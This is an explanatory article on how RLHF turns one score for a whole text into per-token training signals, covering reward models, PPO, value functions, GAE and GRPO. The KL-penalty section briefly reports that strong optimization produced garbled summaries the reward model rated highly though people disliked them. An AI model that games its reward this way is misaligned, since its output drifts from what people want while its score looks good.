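# Assigning credit to individual tokens when a language model is rewarded once for a whole text

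## The problem: one score for a whole summary, many tokens to train

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to the reward. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words it writes, and its reward is commonly one number for the finished text. According to *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026), this is still the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their output. However, the learning algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each token separately, so it needs a way to convert that one number into a value for each token.

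### Summarizing Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team at OpenAI trained a model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The standard method was supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict human-written summaries token by token. The researchers argued that this training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. Human readers easily see the difference, so the team based its training signal on people's opinions of complete summaries.

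The team started with about 3 million Reddit posts that included the posters' own summaries, labelled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). To prevent length from swaying judgements of quality, it kept only the 123,169 posts whose human-written summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. It defined the model's task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. The team fine-tuned a GPT-3-style model on the human summaries and used the result as the starting point for three further steps.

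First, hired labelers read a post and two candidate summaries, then picked the better summary. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. The judgements were noisy even under close supervision. On one subset, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Second, the team trained a reward model, a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison the training loss was

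−log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, rejected summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score therefore has a definite meaning. If one summary scores 1 point above another, the reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer it about 73% of the time. Only differences count, so the team shifted the scale until the human reference summaries averaged 0.

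Third, the team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the summarizing model to score highly. PPO limits how far each round of updates can move the model. This stage needs posts but no reference summaries, so the team could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, with about 5% held out for validation.

People preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the gain came from length, because labelers liked longer summaries and the models learned to write up to the limit. For the larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, OpenAI reports 70%, or 65% after correcting for length.

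These percentages measure the whole pipeline, so they don't show how well any one part of it worked. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made this point within days, in a comment on *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a discussion thread about the paper. Nostalgebraist argued that the paper combines two nearly unrelated ideas: learning a score from human comparisons, and a particular technique for tuning a language model to maximize any given score over complete texts. Good summaries don't show how much each idea contributed, and credit assignment is part of only the second.

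### One token per time step

Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that observes a state, acts, and moves to a new state. Here the policy is the language model being trained, which gives a probability to each possible next token. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt (here, the Reddit post) plus the tokens written so far. At each time step the policy samples one token and adds it to the end of the prefix. Nothing else affects the new state, unlike in a game, where it can also depend on an opponent's move or a dice roll. The episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token. One complete sampled text is called a rollout, and each main training run used a million of them.

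Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model gives rewards only for entire summaries and that they set the discount factor to 1. A discount factor shrinks rewards according to how far off they are, so a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that nearly everyone who trains language models this way does the same, because the score applies to the whole completion and discounting early tokens would be arbitrary. With a factor of 0.99, for example, the first of 48 tokens would receive only about 62% of the final score because of its position.

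One more term enters the reward. The full formula is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives summary y after post x, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the supervised starting model gives it, and β is a constant, 0.05 in the main runs. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the direct forerunner of this work, had already used such a penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries close to the kind that the reward model learned to score sensibly. The second purpose matters a good deal in practice because, when OpenAI's researchers optimized the policy too strongly for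 the score, it produced summaries that people disliked and the reward model rated highly. One began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

The two halves of the formula behave differently when one tries to divide them among tokens. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given its prefix. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty falls apart into one charge per token:

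β log( π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ) )

where yₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is the prefix before it. If the starting model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the policy has raised that to 0.4, the charge is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. If the policy has made the token less probable, the charge is negative and works as a small rebate. Every token thus has a KL bill of its own. The score r(x, y) has no such decomposition. It is the output of a large network that has read the entire summary.

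Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published an open reproduction of the 2020 pipeline and showed the reward for each token in a single completion. The end-of-text token receives the reward model's score, 4.50, and every other token receives only its KL penalty.

The reward model computes a number at every position in a summary, but Huang and colleagues found the numbers before the end unusable as interim scores. The training loss applies only to the number at the end-of-text token, and in the examples they inspected, the values at earlier positions were almost always negative, whatever the final score. A text that reaches the length limit before its end-of-text token therefore has no valid score. Their code gives such a text a fixed score of −1, as they suspect the original did, and this also trains the policy to finish within the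 limit.

### What the update asks for

The policy learns by a method called the policy gradient. In words: after each rollout, shift the model's parameters so that the tokens it wrote become more probable if things went well and less probable if they went badly, in proportion to how well or badly. Lambert writes the core of it in one line, which in the notation used here is

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

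The model's parameters are θ, and Δθ is the change to them. The factor ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make token yₜ more probable after prefix sₜ. Ψₜ (psi) is a single number that measures how good the outcome was. A positive Ψₜ makes the token more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a larger magnitude makes the change larger.

The formula follows from a short calculation. The aim is to raise the average reward over all the texts that the policy might write, each weighted by its probability. Changing θ changes those probabilities, and calculus gives the gradient of a probability as the probability itself times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore itself an average over the policy's own rollouts, of the quantity R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x). That is convenient, because an average over rollouts can be estimated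 by sampling some. The logarithm again splits into a sum over tokens, which leaves

∇J = average over rollouts of Σₜ R(x, y) ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)

with J for the average reward. There is one term per token, and each has a slot for a number in front. In this simplest version the same number, the reward for the whole text, fills every slot.

One refinement is to ignore rewards that a token could not have influenced. Each token's update is then weighted by its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the text. This change leaves the average update the same. In a board game where points are scored along the way, it partly separates the moves, because a late move gets no credit for points won earlier. It barely helps with summaries, because the score comes only at the end. Suppose the score is 4.5 and the KL penalties total 0.3 over the whole text. The return is then 4.2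 from the first token and close to 4.5 from the last. The returns differ only by the KL penalties, which are a few hundredths per token, while the score, which carries the human judgement, is the same for every token.

Stiennon and colleagues print an example post in which a young man asks for advice before his first proper date, when the couple will cycle to the beach. The summary from their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." Suppose another rollout is identical except that it has "driving" instead of "cycling", and the reward model scores it −1.5 because of the error. If the plain return is used as the weight for every token, the update lowers the probability of "driving" with a weight of about −1.5. It does the same to "Going", "first" and "tomorrow", though nothing was wrong with them.

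The formula is exact as an average over unlimited rollouts. The unfair pushes then cancel, because "Going" appears in good summaries of the post as well as bad ones, while "driving" keeps appearing in the worse ones. Real training uses far fewer samples. A million rollouts spread evenly over some 270,000 posts is fewer than four per post, so most of the cancelling has to happen across different posts with different summaries. Lambert names this noise, or variance, as the common problem of the plain method, and it is the practical reason for wanting a better number in each slot. Instead of using the plain return, Stiennon and colleagues trained a second network, a value function, to help supply a separate number for each token.

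### The credit assignment problem

As nostalgebraist comments, the reward model scores an entire sample of N tokens, but for tuning a language model "you want something that tells you how good each token is individually". On this reading, OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to get from the single score to a signal for each token.

Supervised learning supplies a target for every token but doesn't indicate which tokens matter, whereas the human comparisons used in the feedback method that replaced it reflect what matters but don't show where in the text it is. The reward model does seem to contain this information in some form. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, which changes only a few words, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It also scored summaries higher after labelers had improved them with minimal edits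 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of human judges preferred the edited versions. A few tokens can therefore decide the score, but the reward model outputs only a single total.

The algorithm also cannot assign the whole score to the last token just because the score arrives there. In a discussion under the post *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist considered what would happen if each token were trained only on the reward received at its own time step, with everything else in the 2020 set-up unchanged. The policy would stay identical to the starting model until the final token, which would be the only one trained to raise the score. Every other token would receive only its KL penalty, which is minimized by leaving the model unchanged. The algorithm therefore has to assign credit for the final score to the earlier tokens that made the summary better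 or worse.

A Reddit summary is at most 48 tokens long, but a single piece of mathematical reasoning can run from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. When a model works as an agent, browsing the web or repairing software over dozens of turns, a run routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens and is often scored only once, at the end, on whether the task succeeded.

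## How a value function turns one score into a signal for each token

A value function estimates how well an unfinished text will turn out. The value of a prefix, written V(sₜ), is the average return the policy earns when it finishes the text from that prefix. The average covers every ending the policy might write, each weighted by its probability, so the value depends on the policy. A promising opening has a low value if the policy usually finishes it badly.

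Suppose a post says that a meeting is on Monday, and the policy writes the summary "The meeting is on Friday." The summary is seven tokens long, counting the full stop and the end-of-text token. A hurried reader scores it 1 if it looks right and 0 if it looks wrong, and misjudges one summary in ten. If we leave out the KL penalty to keep the arithmetic simple, the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished summary will score 1. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines value the same way for mathematical answers that an automatic checker marks right or wrong.

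After "The meeting is on", this policy writes "Monday" with probability 0.625 and "Friday" with probability 0.375. The reader accepts an accurate summary nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten, so the value is 0.9 after "Monday" and 0.1 after "Friday". Before the choice it is

0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6

The first four words don't affect which day the policy will name, so the value is 0.6 for the post alone and stays at 0.6 through "on". In this rollout the policy wrote "Friday", the reader noticed, and the score was 0.

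### Action value and advantage

The action value, Q(sₜ, yₜ), is the average return if the policy writes one particular token next and then continues as usual. The advantage of the token is the action value minus the value of the prefix:

A(sₜ, yₜ) = Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)

The action value of "Friday" is 0.1, so its advantage is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. "Monday" has an advantage of +0.3. The policy chooses "Monday" with probability 0.625 and "Friday" with probability 0.375, so the weighted advantages cancel (0.625 × 0.3 = 0.375 × 0.5). Advantages always cancel this way because the value of a prefix is the average action value of the possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A token's advantage is therefore how much better or worse it is than the policy's average at that point.

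Adding a token to a prefix always gives exactly one new prefix. Lambert points out that this simplifies the action value to the immediate reward plus the value of the next prefix. The advantage becomes

A(sₜ, yₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward that arrives with token yₜ. When the only reward is a final score, and there is no discount, rₜ is zero for every token except the last. A token's advantage is then the value after it minus the value before it. At the end-of-text token nothing remains to be written, and the score itself takes the place of the "value after".

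For the seven tokens of the "Friday" summary, the differences are 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.5, 0 and −0.1. The −0.5 falls on the fifth token, which names the wrong day. The full stop gets 0 because the summary was already wrong and ending the sentence made it no worse. The −0.1 on the end-of-text token depends on whether the reader happens to notice the error. The reader notices it nine times in ten, which gives the token −0.1, and misses it one time in ten, which gives the token +0.9, so the average is zero.

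The differences also have a fixed total. Written out in a row, they are

[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [score − V(s_T)]

for a text of T tokens. Every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum collapses like a telescope, leaving the score minus V(s₁), the value of the prompt. In the example, 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is what the seven differences add up to. Li and colleagues call this total a credit budget. The score and the prompt fix its size, and the values in between determine which tokens it lands on.

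An error in one of those middle values moves credit from one token to its neighbour. If a value network rated the prefix "The meeting is" at 0.5 instead of 0.6, "is" would receive −0.1 and "on" would receive +0.1. The total would still be −0.6, so a correct total is no evidence that each token got the right amount.

### The score still arrives at the last token

Adding a value function does not change the rewards, and the whole score stays at the end-of-text token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives PPO exactly this reward sequence. Some standard descriptions can suggest that the value function divides the score among the tokens. Lambert, for instance, writes that PPO gives every token a different value, "discounting from the final reward achieved at the EOS token" (EOS stands for end of sequence).

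The value function changes the number that each outcome is compared with. The "Friday" summary scored 0, so dividing its score among its tokens would give each one 0. With the value function, the tokens' signals add up to −0.6, because summaries of this post usually do better and the value of the prompt was 0.6. If the policy had written "Monday" and scored 1, the total would have been +0.4. For a harder post, where the value of the prompt was only 0.2, the same score of 1 would have produced +0.8.

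A number subtracted from the return in this way is called a baseline. It can be anything that depends on the prefix, provided that it doesn't depend on the token being judged, and it leaves the average update unchanged. The proof takes one line. The baseline's average contribution at a given prefix is the baseline multiplied by

Σ π(y | s) ∇ log π(y | s) = Σ ∇ π(y | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The first step uses the same identity as the policy gradient itself. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all the next tokens add up to 1, whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no gradient.

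A baseline therefore reduces noise without changing what the policy learns on average. For example, the word "The" has no influence on the day, so every push it receives is noise, and the size of that noise depends on the average squared weight on its gradient. With the plain return, the weight is 1 in 60% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, so the average square is 0.6. With the value subtracted, the weight is +0.4 or −0.6, and the average square falls to 0.24. With the true advantage, it is 0. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance but is not known in practice, so a training algorithm has to estimate it.

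### Training the value network

A value network is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number at each position. It learns by regression. For every prefix in every rollout, the loss is the squared gap between the network's prediction and the return that actually followed:

( V(sₜ) − Gₜ )²

with Gₜ for the return from position t. If there is a KL penalty, Gₜ includes the charges still to come, so the network learns to predict the final score less those charges.

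The "Friday" rollout supplies seven training examples, one for each prefix from the post alone to the finished sentence, all with a target of 0. A rollout that says "Monday" and satisfies the reader supplies seven examples with a target of 1. The five prefixes up to "on" appear in both kinds of rollout, with a target of 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so the network's prediction for those prefixes settles at 0.6. For prefixes that contain "Friday", it settles at 0.1. The network learns this drop from scores for whole summaries, without anyone marking "Friday" as the mistake.

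Real training uses only a few rollouts per post, too few to average over repeated visits to the same prefix, so the network has to generalize across posts. In a small sample, chance can make "the" look harmful, for instance if seven of the first ten summaries that contain it happen to score badly. Over many summaries, the word appears in good and bad ones alike, so training removes any change in the prediction at "the" because it would only add to the squared error. When a summary gives a day that contradicts the post, however, the score is consistently low, and a network that can compare the two texts reduces its error by lowering its prediction at that day.

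Grammar also contributes to this flatness, because a word that grammar makes nearly certain can't have a large advantage. Suppose the policy writes "the" at some position with probability p. The value before the word is the average of the values after "the" and after its alternatives, weighted by their probabilities. The advantage of "the" is therefore (1 − p) times the difference between the value after "the" and the average value after the alternatives. If p is 0.99 and scores lie between 0 and 1, this advantage must lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The limit is looser where the policy has a reasonable chance of writing another word, such as "a".

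Schulman and colleagues calculate advantages before training the value network on the current batch. In the extreme case they describe, a network that had already memorized the batch would predict every outcome perfectly, so all the differences would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. In the example, a network that had memorized this rollout's score would value every prefix at 0, including the ones before the mistake, so "Friday" would receive no blame.

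### A separate network, copied from the reward model

The policy and the value function can share one network with two output layers, as in OpenAI's 2019 work on fine-tuning from human preferences. Sharing saves memory, but the value function's regression loss then alters the same parameters that generate the text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function a Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) with separate parameters so that its updates would not partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

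They tested the decision with an ablation, an experiment that changes one component and keeps the rest. Separate networks reached a clearly higher reward than a shared one, which supports the choice of architecture. The comparison used the reward during training and had no human judges. Both versions had a value function, so the experiment doesn't show how much the token-level values themselves added.

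Shen and colleagues estimate that adding a separate value network the same size as the policy roughly doubles memory and computation. In the summarization work, the policy, the value function and the reward model were all the same size, and the KL penalty also needs a frozen copy of the starting model.

A separate value network can still start from the reward model's parameters, as Stiennon and colleagues' did. The reward model has already learned from tens of thousands of human comparisons to check a summary against a post, which is most of what a value function for summaries needs to do. But the reward model's outputs at positions before the end are unusable, and a value network copied from it starts with the same outputs.

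Huang and colleagues used this starting point in their reproduction. They report that the values at first look just like the reward model's raw outputs. Regression on the final return then changes the values, and the trained value network in effect acts as a reward model for each token. Huang and colleagues recommend this starting point because earlier work found that it improves the first policy updates and reduces drift from the original model.

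### Generalized advantage estimation

The differences between neighbouring values are exact advantages only if the values are right. If a value network doesn't detect the wrong day, it might assign 0.6 to every prefix of the "Friday" summary. The first six differences would then be 0, and the difference at the end-of-text token would be −0.6. "Friday" would get no blame in any rollout, so the estimate would be biased, and more rollouts wouldn't correct it.

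The alternative is to subtract the value before the token from the final score. "Friday" then gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, even though the network did not lower its value estimate after that token. Over many readings of summaries that say "Friday", the estimate averages −0.5, which is the true advantage. However, it has high variance because it attributes to each token everything that happened afterwards, so "The" also gets −0.6.

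Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, is a way of mixing the two. Schulman and colleagues begin with a family of estimates that look different distances ahead. The first compares the value before a token with the value one token later, the next with the value two tokens later, and so on up to the final score. GAE takes a weighted average of them all. A parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the weights, which shrink by a factor of λ with each extra step of looking ahead. The average simplifies to

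Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) is the difference at token t, and the hat on A marks an estimate. The full formula also has a discount factor, which is 1 here. In code, the calculation runs backwards from the end of the text, with Âₜ = δₜ + λ Âₜ₊₁.

With λ = 0.95, the end-of-text token keeps its −0.1. The full stop gets 0 + 0.95 × (−0.1) = −0.095. "Friday" gets −0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.095), or about −0.59, and each earlier word gets 95% of the next token's number.

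| Token | Value before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.6 |
| meeting | 0.6 | 0 | −0.51 | −0.6 |
| is | 0.6 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.6 |
| on | 0.6 | 0 | −0.56 | −0.6 |
| Friday | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.59 | −0.6 |
| . | 0.1 | 0 | −0.095 | −0.1 |
| end of text | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

At λ = 0, the algorithm relies entirely on the value network and puts nearly all the blame on "Friday". At λ = 1, it relies on the observed score and uses the network only as a baseline. In a text this short, a setting of 0.95 behaves almost like 1. "The" receives about 80% as much blame as "Friday", even though the value network in this example is perfect and its estimate doesn't change across "The".

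The tokens after the mistake receive a much smaller penalty. By the time the policy writes the full stop, the expected score has already fallen to 0.1, so that token is penalized only for the remaining drop. A high lambda therefore spreads the penalty for an error to the tokens before it, but hardly at all to those after it.

The penalty on the words before the error averages out only over many rollouts. At λ = 1, "on" receives −0.6 in the 40% of rollouts that score 0 and +0.4 in the 60% that score 1, so its average is zero, while the average for "Friday" stays at −0.5. But a single update uses only the rollouts in its batch, and in this one the algorithm lowers the probability of "The", "meeting", "is" and "on" along with that of "Friday".

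The table also shows that the value function divides up the score only when λ = 0. That column adds up to −0.6, the score minus the value of the prompt. The column for 0.95 adds up to about −2.87 and the column for 1 to −3.2, because the same drop in value counts again for every token before it.

In practice, summarization models are trained with a high λ. Stiennon and colleagues set it to 0.95 in 2020, and Huang and colleagues kept that value in their 2024 replication. At 0.95, a token's influence on an earlier one halves about every 13 or 14 tokens, so a mistake near the end of a 48-token summary noticeably lowers the advantages of much of the text before it. The replication then rescales the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. When the batch average is negative, this gives a token whose advantage was exactly zero a small positive one, so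 training slightly favors it.

The figure of 0.95 comes from a different kind of task. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and to stand up, and found that values of λ from 0.9 to 0.99 usually worked best, while λ = 0 led to excessive bias and poor performance. Their walking robots earned a reward at every time step, mostly for forward speed, so an action began to affect the reward almost at once. A language model that receives one score at the end gets no such early feedback.

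### When the text is long

With λ = 0.95, a good deal of the final outcome reaches the earlier words of a summary, but almost none reaches the early tokens of a long piece of reasoning. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper on training reasoning models, points out that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. A token 100 places before the end therefore receives about 0.6% of the last difference, the one that contains the actual score. The first token of a 48-token summary receives about 9%, and a token 1,000 places before the end receives less than one part in 10²².

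The final score can then affect early tokens only through the value function. If the network's value drops where the reasoning goes wrong, the mistaken tokens receive the penalty, however far they are from the end. If the value drops only when the wrong answer appears hundreds of tokens later, the mistaken tokens receive almost no penalty, and it falls on the tokens just before the answer instead.

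Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in practice, along with a second one, in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (CoT means chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, and an automatic checker gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under the standard recipe (λ = 0.95 and a value network copied from a reward model), the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. It solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) on the first attempt.

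Yuan and colleagues trace part of the collapse to starting the value network as a copy of the reward model. A reward model tends to give unfinished text a low score, and the shorter the text, the lower the score. The copy's values therefore start out rising as the text grows, whatever it contains, so each difference between neighbouring values is positive. Because GAE adds later differences to earlier tokens, the tokens nearest the start get the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted advantages against position, and they argue that it led the policy to favour early tokens and stop sooner.

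Their remedy is to train the value network before the policy changes. They hold the policy fixed, sample answers from it and fit the network to the returns. The loss falls quickly at first, which they interpret as the network finding the right range of numbers. They believe the network learns which tokens are better than others during the slower fall that follows. After 100 steps of subsequent reinforcement learning, the model solved 20.6% of the AIME problems when the value network had been pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% for 100 steps and 25.1% for 150. They suggest that the network pretrained for 150 steps overfitted.

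The other part of the collapse involves λ, which usually sets both the advantages that train the policy and the targets that train the value network. As Shen and colleagues explain, the usual target for a prefix is the network's old value plus the GAE advantage. At λ = 1, this is the observed return. At λ = 0.95, the target for a prefix hundreds of tokens from the end is built almost entirely from the network's own predictions over the next few dozen tokens. If those predictions are wrong, the network is trained toward a wrong value for the prefix, and the effect of the final score spreads back through the text only over many rounds of training.

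Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target on their robots and noticed no difference. For long reasoning, Yuan and colleagues recommend a lambda of 1 for the value network, so that its estimate for every prefix is trained directly on the score, and a lower lambda for the policy, to keep its updates from becoming too noisy. They argue that regression tolerates noisy targets better than the policy update does. With both pretraining and separate lambdas, accuracy on AIME rose from 5.6% to 41.9%.

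They also varied the policy's lambda while keeping the value network's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The test has only a few dozen problems, so the gap between 0.95 and 0.99 means little. The 12-point drop at λ = 1 is less likely to be noise. It suggests that the value network was useful as more than a baseline, because the policy learned better when the network's later estimates affected which tokens were credited.

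The evidence for the value network's own lambda is weaker. The run that the paper describes as lacking separate lambdas and the run with both lambdas set to 1 have the same AIME and science-question scores, and differ only in their programming scores. If the two runs used the same configuration, the published comparisons don't include a pretrained value network that continued training with lambda at 0.95, and the argument against this relies mainly on the calculation of how fast the signal decays.

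*VAPO* keeps λ = 1 for the value network and makes the policy's lambda depend on the length of the text:

λ = 1 − 1/(α l)

where l is the number of tokens and α is a constant that the researchers choose. The reasoning starts from the sum of the weights, 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ) and is a rough measure of how many tokens ahead GAE looks. At λ = 0.95 this is 20 tokens, whether the text has 50 tokens or 50,000. The new formula makes it αl, a fixed fraction of the text. If α were 0.1, a 1,000-token answer would get a window of 100 tokens and a λ of 0.99, and a 10,000-token answer would get 1,000 tokens and 0.999.

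This keeps the window from becoming negligible as texts grow, but it doesn't by itself carry the score back to the beginning. In a long text, the last difference has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, regardless of length. The weight is 37% with α = 1 and less than 0.005% with α = 0.1. Unless α is large, credit for the opening of a long answer still depends on the value network's estimate changing close to the tokens that change the expected score.

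## Should words like "the" share the blame for a bad summary?

If a summary gives the wrong day for a meeting, training at a high lambda lowers the probability of "The" and "is" along with that of the wrong day. Words like these are function words, which do mainly grammatical work. The case against penalizing them has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training should make a token less likely only if the token lowers the expected score compared with its alternatives.
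2. Most function words, in most places, do not change the expected score.
3. Training should therefore not penalize them in the way it penalizes the word that made the summary false.

The first premise follows from the aim of raising the average score. If a summary would have scored just as badly with "A" in place of "The", moving probability from one word to the other does not raise the average, and the advantage of "The" is zero.

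The second premise is empirical. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) similarly expected that most of the tokens a model is likely to write would change only the surface of a text, and then looked for exceptions.

Even if both premises are true, there is a strong objection to the conclusion. An algorithm that penalizes every token equally already has no effect on harmless words, on average.

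### Equal penalties are right on average

Suppose the algorithm weights every token by the final score of the whole text. With Q(s, y) for the action value of token y after prefix s, the average update at that prefix is

Σ π(y | s) Q(s, y) ∇ log π(y | s)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If the choice of word makes no difference to the expected score, Q(s, y) is the same number for every y. That number is the value V(s), and it moves outside the sum:

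V(s) Σ π(y | s) ∇ log π(y | s) = V(s) × 0 = 0

The remaining sum is always zero, which is why a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online course on reinforcement learning, calls this result the expected grad-log-prob lemma.

Equal weights also give the right average update for words that do matter. By the lemma, replacing Q(s, y) with the true advantage, Q(s, y) − V(s), leaves the sum unchanged. With unlimited samples, weighting every token by its text's plain score therefore produces the same update as weighting each token by its exact advantage.

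A two-token example shows what happens with few samples. A policy first writes "The" or "A", each with probability 0.5. It then writes a right or a wrong fact, also with probability 0.5 each, regardless of the article. A right fact scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. After subtracting a baseline of 0.5, both tokens get a weight of +0.5 if the fact is right and −0.5 if it is wrong.

Every sample makes the right fact more probable, whether it puts a weight of +0.5 on a right fact or a weight of −0.5 on a wrong one.

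The pushes on the article conflict. "The" gets +0.5 half the time and −0.5 half the time, and so does "A". The expected push is zero, but the average over 8 samples has a standard deviation of 0.5/√8, or about 0.18. The pushes toward "The" and "A" balance exactly in only 27% of such batches. In the other 73%, the policy ends up slightly favouring one article by chance.

Sharing the blame therefore adds noise to the updates for function words, but not bias. Appearing in bad summaries doesn't make a harmless word steadily less likely, but each update shifts its probability slightly at random, so the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

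The noise grows with length. Suppose a 48-token summary has one fact and 47 words chosen as arbitrarily as the article in the two-token example. If we treat each word's noise as a separate direction, the combined noise over 8 samples is √47 × 0.18, or about 1.2, while the useful push on the fact is still 0.5. Restoring the two-token example's ratio of useful push to noise would take 47 times as many samples. Real text has far fewer free choices, so this example exaggerates the effect.

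In general, according to *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026), the variance of an update over T tokens contains T terms for the individual tokens and T(T − 1)/2 terms for how pairs of tokens vary together. The variance grows in proportion to length if the pairs are uncorrelated, as they are in the example, and with the square of the length in the worst case. This growth comes from the length of the text, because with one final score, treating the whole text as a single action gives exactly the same gradient as treating each token as a separate action. Jang wrote the note to correct a podcast remark that had attributed the growth to treating tokens as separate actions.

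### When the noise does not cancel

The proof assumes that the samples come from the current policy and that each one counts in full. Training algorithms often violate both assumptions to get more out of each batch.

*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several texts for each prompt and gives every token of a text the same advantage, based on how the text's score compares with the group's average. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so increases and decreases in the probability of a word that good and bad texts share tend to cancel when the whole group is in one update.

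Most training software, however, splits a batch at random into mini-batches and updates the policy after each one. A good text and its bad counterpart can then end up in different updates. The policy changes between them, so the second update no longer exactly cancels the first. When Cheng and colleagues put the good and bad texts in separate mini-batches, performance dropped substantially. The experiment disrupted cancellation for every kind of token, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from harmless words.

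Reusing rollouts adds to the problem. In the two-token example, the errors from four fresh batches of 8 samples would be independent, and their sum would have a standard deviation of about 0.35. Four passes over the same 8 samples repeat one error four times, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.71 if the gradient stays roughly constant.

PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, based on the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the text. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes an upper limit, often 1.2 or 1.28, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it falls below a lower limit, often 0.8. Clipping therefore removes some pushes but keeps the opposite ones, so the average push on a harmless word is no longer exactly zero.

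Clipping can help. Suppose early updates have by chance raised the probability of "The" from 0.5 to 0.62 and lowered that of "A" from 0.5 to 0.38. The ratio of new to old probability for "A" is 0.76, so clipping removes the samples that would lower it further, and the remaining samples tend to move both probabilities back toward 0.5.

Clipping affects some tokens more than others, though. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) tracks gradients while a 7-billion-parameter model learns mathematics with GRPO. Low-probability tokens have much larger gradients than high-probability ones while the policy is close to the one that wrote the texts. As the two policies diverge, clipping removes most of the low-probability tokens' contribution, and high-probability tokens dominate.

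### Why a penalty hardly moves a forced word

Two tokens with the same penalty can move by very different amounts. A language model first gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logarithm of a token's probability is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits, and the derivative with respect to the token's own logit is

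∂ log π(y | s) / ∂z(y) = 1 − π(y | s)

where z(y) is the logit. The push on a token is therefore its weight multiplied by one minus its probability. After "instead", grammar might make "of" 98% probable. A weight of −0.5 then pushes its logit by only −0.01. A wrong name with probability 0.4 and the same weight gets a push of −0.3, which is 30 times as large.

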